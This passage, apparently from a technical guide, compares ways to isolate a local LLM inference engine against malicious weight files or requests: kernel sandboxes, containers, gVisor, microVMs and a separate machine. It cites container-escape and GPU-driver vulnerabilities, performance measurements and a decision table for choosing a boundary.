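Patches can also be slow to arrive. On August 6, the kernel's maintainers fixed CVE-2026-80521, a flaw in Unix sockets that lets a program in a container become root on the host. Ubuntu still had not shipped the fix when the security company DepthFirst published exploit code in late September, according to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026). Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes DepthFirst's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published so far in 2026. That number overstates the danger to an engine, because the maintainers give CVE numbers to a very wide range of bug fixes, many in code an engine never reaches.

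The Linux sandbox in the worked example would probably have stopped Dirty Frag. The exploit combines two flaws. One requires the attacker to create a namespace and the other uses an unusual network protocol, and the launcher's filter blocks both. The filter also blocks new Unix sockets, but it should block `socketpair` too, which creates a connected pair of them. An engine with an Nvidia card may need Unix sockets, and allowing them would expose the flawed code again. No filter helps if the flaw is in something the engine has to use, such as file reads or memory management.

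Using a graphics card lets an attacker reach its driver too. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver on September 30, 2026, 63 of them high severity. The flaws were in places such as the driver's kernel code and the card's firmware. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that an earlier update in May fixed 14 flaws, the worst with a score of 8.8. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, lists fixes from the same month for two of Nvidia's products for serving models. To escape through the driver, an attacker needs one flaw in the engine and another in the driver, and Nvidia was patching both kinds in the same period.

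However, a kernel flaw doesn't always let an attacker escape a container. In Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends*, a tester used Copy Fail to become root inside a container almost immediately but could not reach the host, because other layers of protection prevented it. This was one person's attempt with one flaw, and DepthFirst's exploit reached the host through a different one.

### Containers

On Linux, a container is an ordinary process with namespaces, a seccomp filter and resource caps around it. It makes the engine easy to package and gives it a private file tree, but it still runs on the host's kernel. With Docker's default settings, a container is weaker in some respects than the worked sandbox, because it allows far more system calls and doesn't block outgoing connections. Container software can also have flaws. shayon.dev describes one from 2024 in runc, the program that starts most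 containers. runc left a file open by mistake, and programs in the container could use it to reach the host's files even though their private file tree was intact.

Wang and Zheng compared Docker with Sandlock on a six-core AMD machine with 8 GB of memory. They ran the small program `/bin/echo` 20 times in each. A typical run took about 6 ms in Sandlock and roughly a quarter of a second in Docker, about 44 times as long. They then tested the Redis database five times with 100,000 requests from 50 simulated clients. Redis handled 75,200 writes per second in Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox. In Docker, it reached about 76% of its speed with no sandbox.

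These differences matter much less for an inference engine, which starts once and spends most of its time on arithmetic, than for an agent that runs hundreds of short commands. A container can also use the graphics card at full speed, but only by calling the host's driver directly.

### A substitute kernel

gVisor, whose GPU proxy appeared earlier, puts a second kernel between the engine and the host. This program, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process and carries out about 200 Linux system calls itself. It needs only about 70 of the host's calls to do so, and a separate process opens files for it. An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry first, and then find a flaw in the host that those few calls can reach. The Sentry has had flaws too, but it is much smaller than Linux, and its developers wrote it in Go, which prevents many memory errors.

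The engine's arithmetic still runs directly on the processor, so gVisor mainly slows system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in a healthcare company, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new TCP connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file read times. At that rate, a model that normally loads in five seconds would take six or seven. llama-server maps its weights into memory instead of reading them in order, so its slowdown could differ. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) also measured slower memory allocation, which happens because gVisor keeps two layers of memory mappings.

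gVisor runs only on Linux, but its default mode doesn't need the processor's virtualization features. This makes it useful on rented servers that don't offer them. With an Nvidia card, the commands that its proxy accepts still reach the host's driver.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, and the processor keeps the VM's memory separate from the host's. A microVM is a VM with most of the emulated hardware removed. If a compromised engine exploits the VM's kernel, it gains control of only the VM. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the processor, the program that runs the VM, or the host code that handles the VM's devices.

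The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes one such flaw, which became public in October. A researcher found it with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cloud company Vercel runs each customer's code in Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software. The researcher could read the host's memory about 32 bytes at a time by sending malformed network packets from inside a microVM. On the researcher's own test machines, the flaw also gave full control of the host. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, so the VM's separate kernel did not protect against it.

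An engine can avoid that particular route because it doesn't need a network card at all. Its VM can talk to the host through a virtual socket, a direct channel between the two. In outline:

```
vm.system_disk  = engine image, read-only
vm.data_disk    = weights image, read-only
vm.memory       = 10 GB
vm.network_card = none
vm.socket       = relay on the host, 127.0.0.1 port 8080
```

A small bridge inside the guest passes requests from the virtual socket to llama-server. The guest has no network card, so the engine has no outbound network access, and the read-only disks protect the stored model. Blocking child processes is harder from outside the guest, so the Linux launcher should still confine the engine inside it.

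A VM doesn't impose these rules by itself. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS that gives the agent write access to the current folder and leaves the network open until the user turns it off. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Vercel enforces its network rules on the host, where code in the guest cannot change them. A sandbox for an inference engine should do the same.

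**Start-up.** *Nanvix* (2026) measures how long a tiny web server takes to start and send its first reply under several kinds of isolation on a 20-core Intel server. Over 1,000 runs each, the median was 3 ms for an ordinary process, 161 ms for gVisor and 1,055 ms for Firecracker. Restoring Firecracker from a snapshot, a saved copy of a VM that has already booted, took 69 ms. Wang and Zheng list about 100 ms for Firecracker, but they did not measure it, and the *Nanvix* figure also includes setting up the network and the web server. An extra second at start-up matters little for an engine that runs all day.

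**Speed.** *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) has the best measurement for inference. It tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a 32-core Intel Xeon processor, with 1,024 tokens of input and 128 of output. Inference was between 1.82% and 5.38% slower in an ordinary VM than on the bare machine. A 5.38% slowdown would reduce the worked example's limit from 18 tokens per second to about 17. The test used Intel's extension for PyTorch, so llama.cpp may slow down slightly more or less.

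Two llama-server processes on one host can share a single copy of a mapped weights file, but two VMs normally need a copy each, so the 5 GB model takes 10 GB. A VM also tends to keep memory it no longer uses. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes DeepSeek's system for running agents' code, explains that a guest with more memory than it needs is under little pressure to release idle pages.

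**GPU access.** Firecracker leaves out GPU support to save memory and start faster, as *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) notes. Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU, two other programs for running VMs, can pass a whole card to the guest. *MaLV-OS* (2025) found that training took 13% longer on average with passed-through cards, and that the slowdown grew as the number of cards rose from one to eight. That is weak evidence about inference on one card, which moves less data. Sharing one card among several VMs saves money but adds another program that guests can attack. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) records a flaw that might let a malicious guest run code in Nvidia's sharing software.

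Linux can run VMs through KVM, macOS through Apple's Virtualization framework, and Windows through Hyper-V. Apple's newer Containerization framework runs each container in its own small VM.

### A separate machine

The strongest boundary is a second computer that runs only the engine and has no route to the internet. A kernel or driver flaw then exposes that computer and the prompts sent to it, but not the user's files or passwords. The engine gets all the memory and the full speed of the card. The owner has to buy the hardware, keep it patched, and carry in models and updates by hand.

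The computer still needs a link to its clients, and a compromised engine could use that link to attack them. A firewall outside the computer should let clients connect to the engine's port and block every connection in the other direction. The computer should hold nothing else of value.

| Boundary | What an attacker in the engine needs next | Typical start-up | Memory | GPU | Systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
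| Kernel sandbox | A host kernel or driver flaw within the rules | About 5 ms extra | Almost none extra | Host's driver | All three |
| Container | The same, usually with looser rules | About 0.25 s | Little extra | Host's driver | Linux; inside a VM elsewhere |
| gVisor | A flaw in the Sentry, then one in the host | About 0.16 s | Some extra | Selected Nvidia cards, host's driver | Linux |
| MicroVM | Usually a guest kernel flaw, then one in the host | About 1 s, or under 0.1 s from a snapshot | Guest system and its own copy of the weights | Whole card, with some VM software | All three, but no card passthrough on Macs |
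| Separate machine | A flaw in a client or the firewall | Full boot, or always on | A whole computer's | Full | All three |

The start-up times come from different machines and tests, so small differences between them mean little.

### Do downloaded weights need a hardware boundary?

Flynn's developers believe a shared kernel is not enough, because a flaw in a model parser could lead to an attack on the kernel. The flaws that Tokarev and Itach found in llama.cpp support the concern about parsers, and Copy Fail and Dirty Frag support the concern about the kernel. According to pkg.go.dev, a policy may explicitly allow a substitute kernel such as gVisor instead of a VM, but the default policy does not. Some of the most vocal advocates of VMs have a commercial interest in them, though. Edera, for example, which published *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security*, sells a product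 that isolates containers in VMs.

shayon.dev argues that on a developer's own computer, an agent reading SSH keys or contacting the wrong server by mistake is a likelier problem than a kernel attack, and that kernel rules prevent such mistakes well. Wang and Zheng likewise do not aim for Sandlock to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend microVMs where hostile customers share a machine. Prasakis adds that whether Seatbelt is weaker than a microVM depends on the attacks in question.

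The case for kernel sandboxes is weaker for weights than for agents. A careless agent won't exploit the kernel, but someone who hides an attack in a weights file may well try. They can include a published exploit, put the file on a public site and wait for someone whose system is behind on updates, so they don't need a secret kernel flaw. A single-user machine isn't much safer, since the attacker wants that user's keys and documents.

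Most people, however, download popular models from publishers they recognise. To attack them, someone would first have to compromise the publisher or the site, then get past the engine, the filter and the latest patches. A strict kernel sandbox is reasonable protection against such an attack. For a file from an unknown account, a VM is worth the extra second and the loss of a few per cent in speed.

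### A decision rule

Whether a shared kernel is enough depends on how likely a hostile file or request is to reach the engine and how much harm an escape would do.

| | Ordinary personal data | Data whose loss would seriously harm someone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known weights and trusted clients | Kernel sandbox | Virtual machine |
| Unknown weights or untrusted clients | Virtual machine | Separate machine |

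Weights count as known if they come from a publisher with a reputation to lose and the file's hash matches one from that publisher. Clients count as trusted if the operator would be comfortable giving their users an account on the machine. A server that accepts requests from any web page has untrusted clients, even if it listens only on loopback. The data column covers everything on the host, including passwords and files that never appear in a prompt.

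Someone who runs a well-known model on a laptop for private use therefore needs only the kernel sandbox, whether or not the model uses the graphics card. A modified version from an anonymous account should run in a VM on the same laptop, using only the CPU. A clinic that summarises patient records with a known model, for its own staff, should also use a VM. To test models from unknown publishers on those records, the clinic needs a separate machine.

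If a VM isn't possible on Linux, the next best choice is gVisor with the engine running on the CPU. The launcher's required set should include everything the table requires, so that the engine stops if the VM is missing instead of falling back to the host's kernel.
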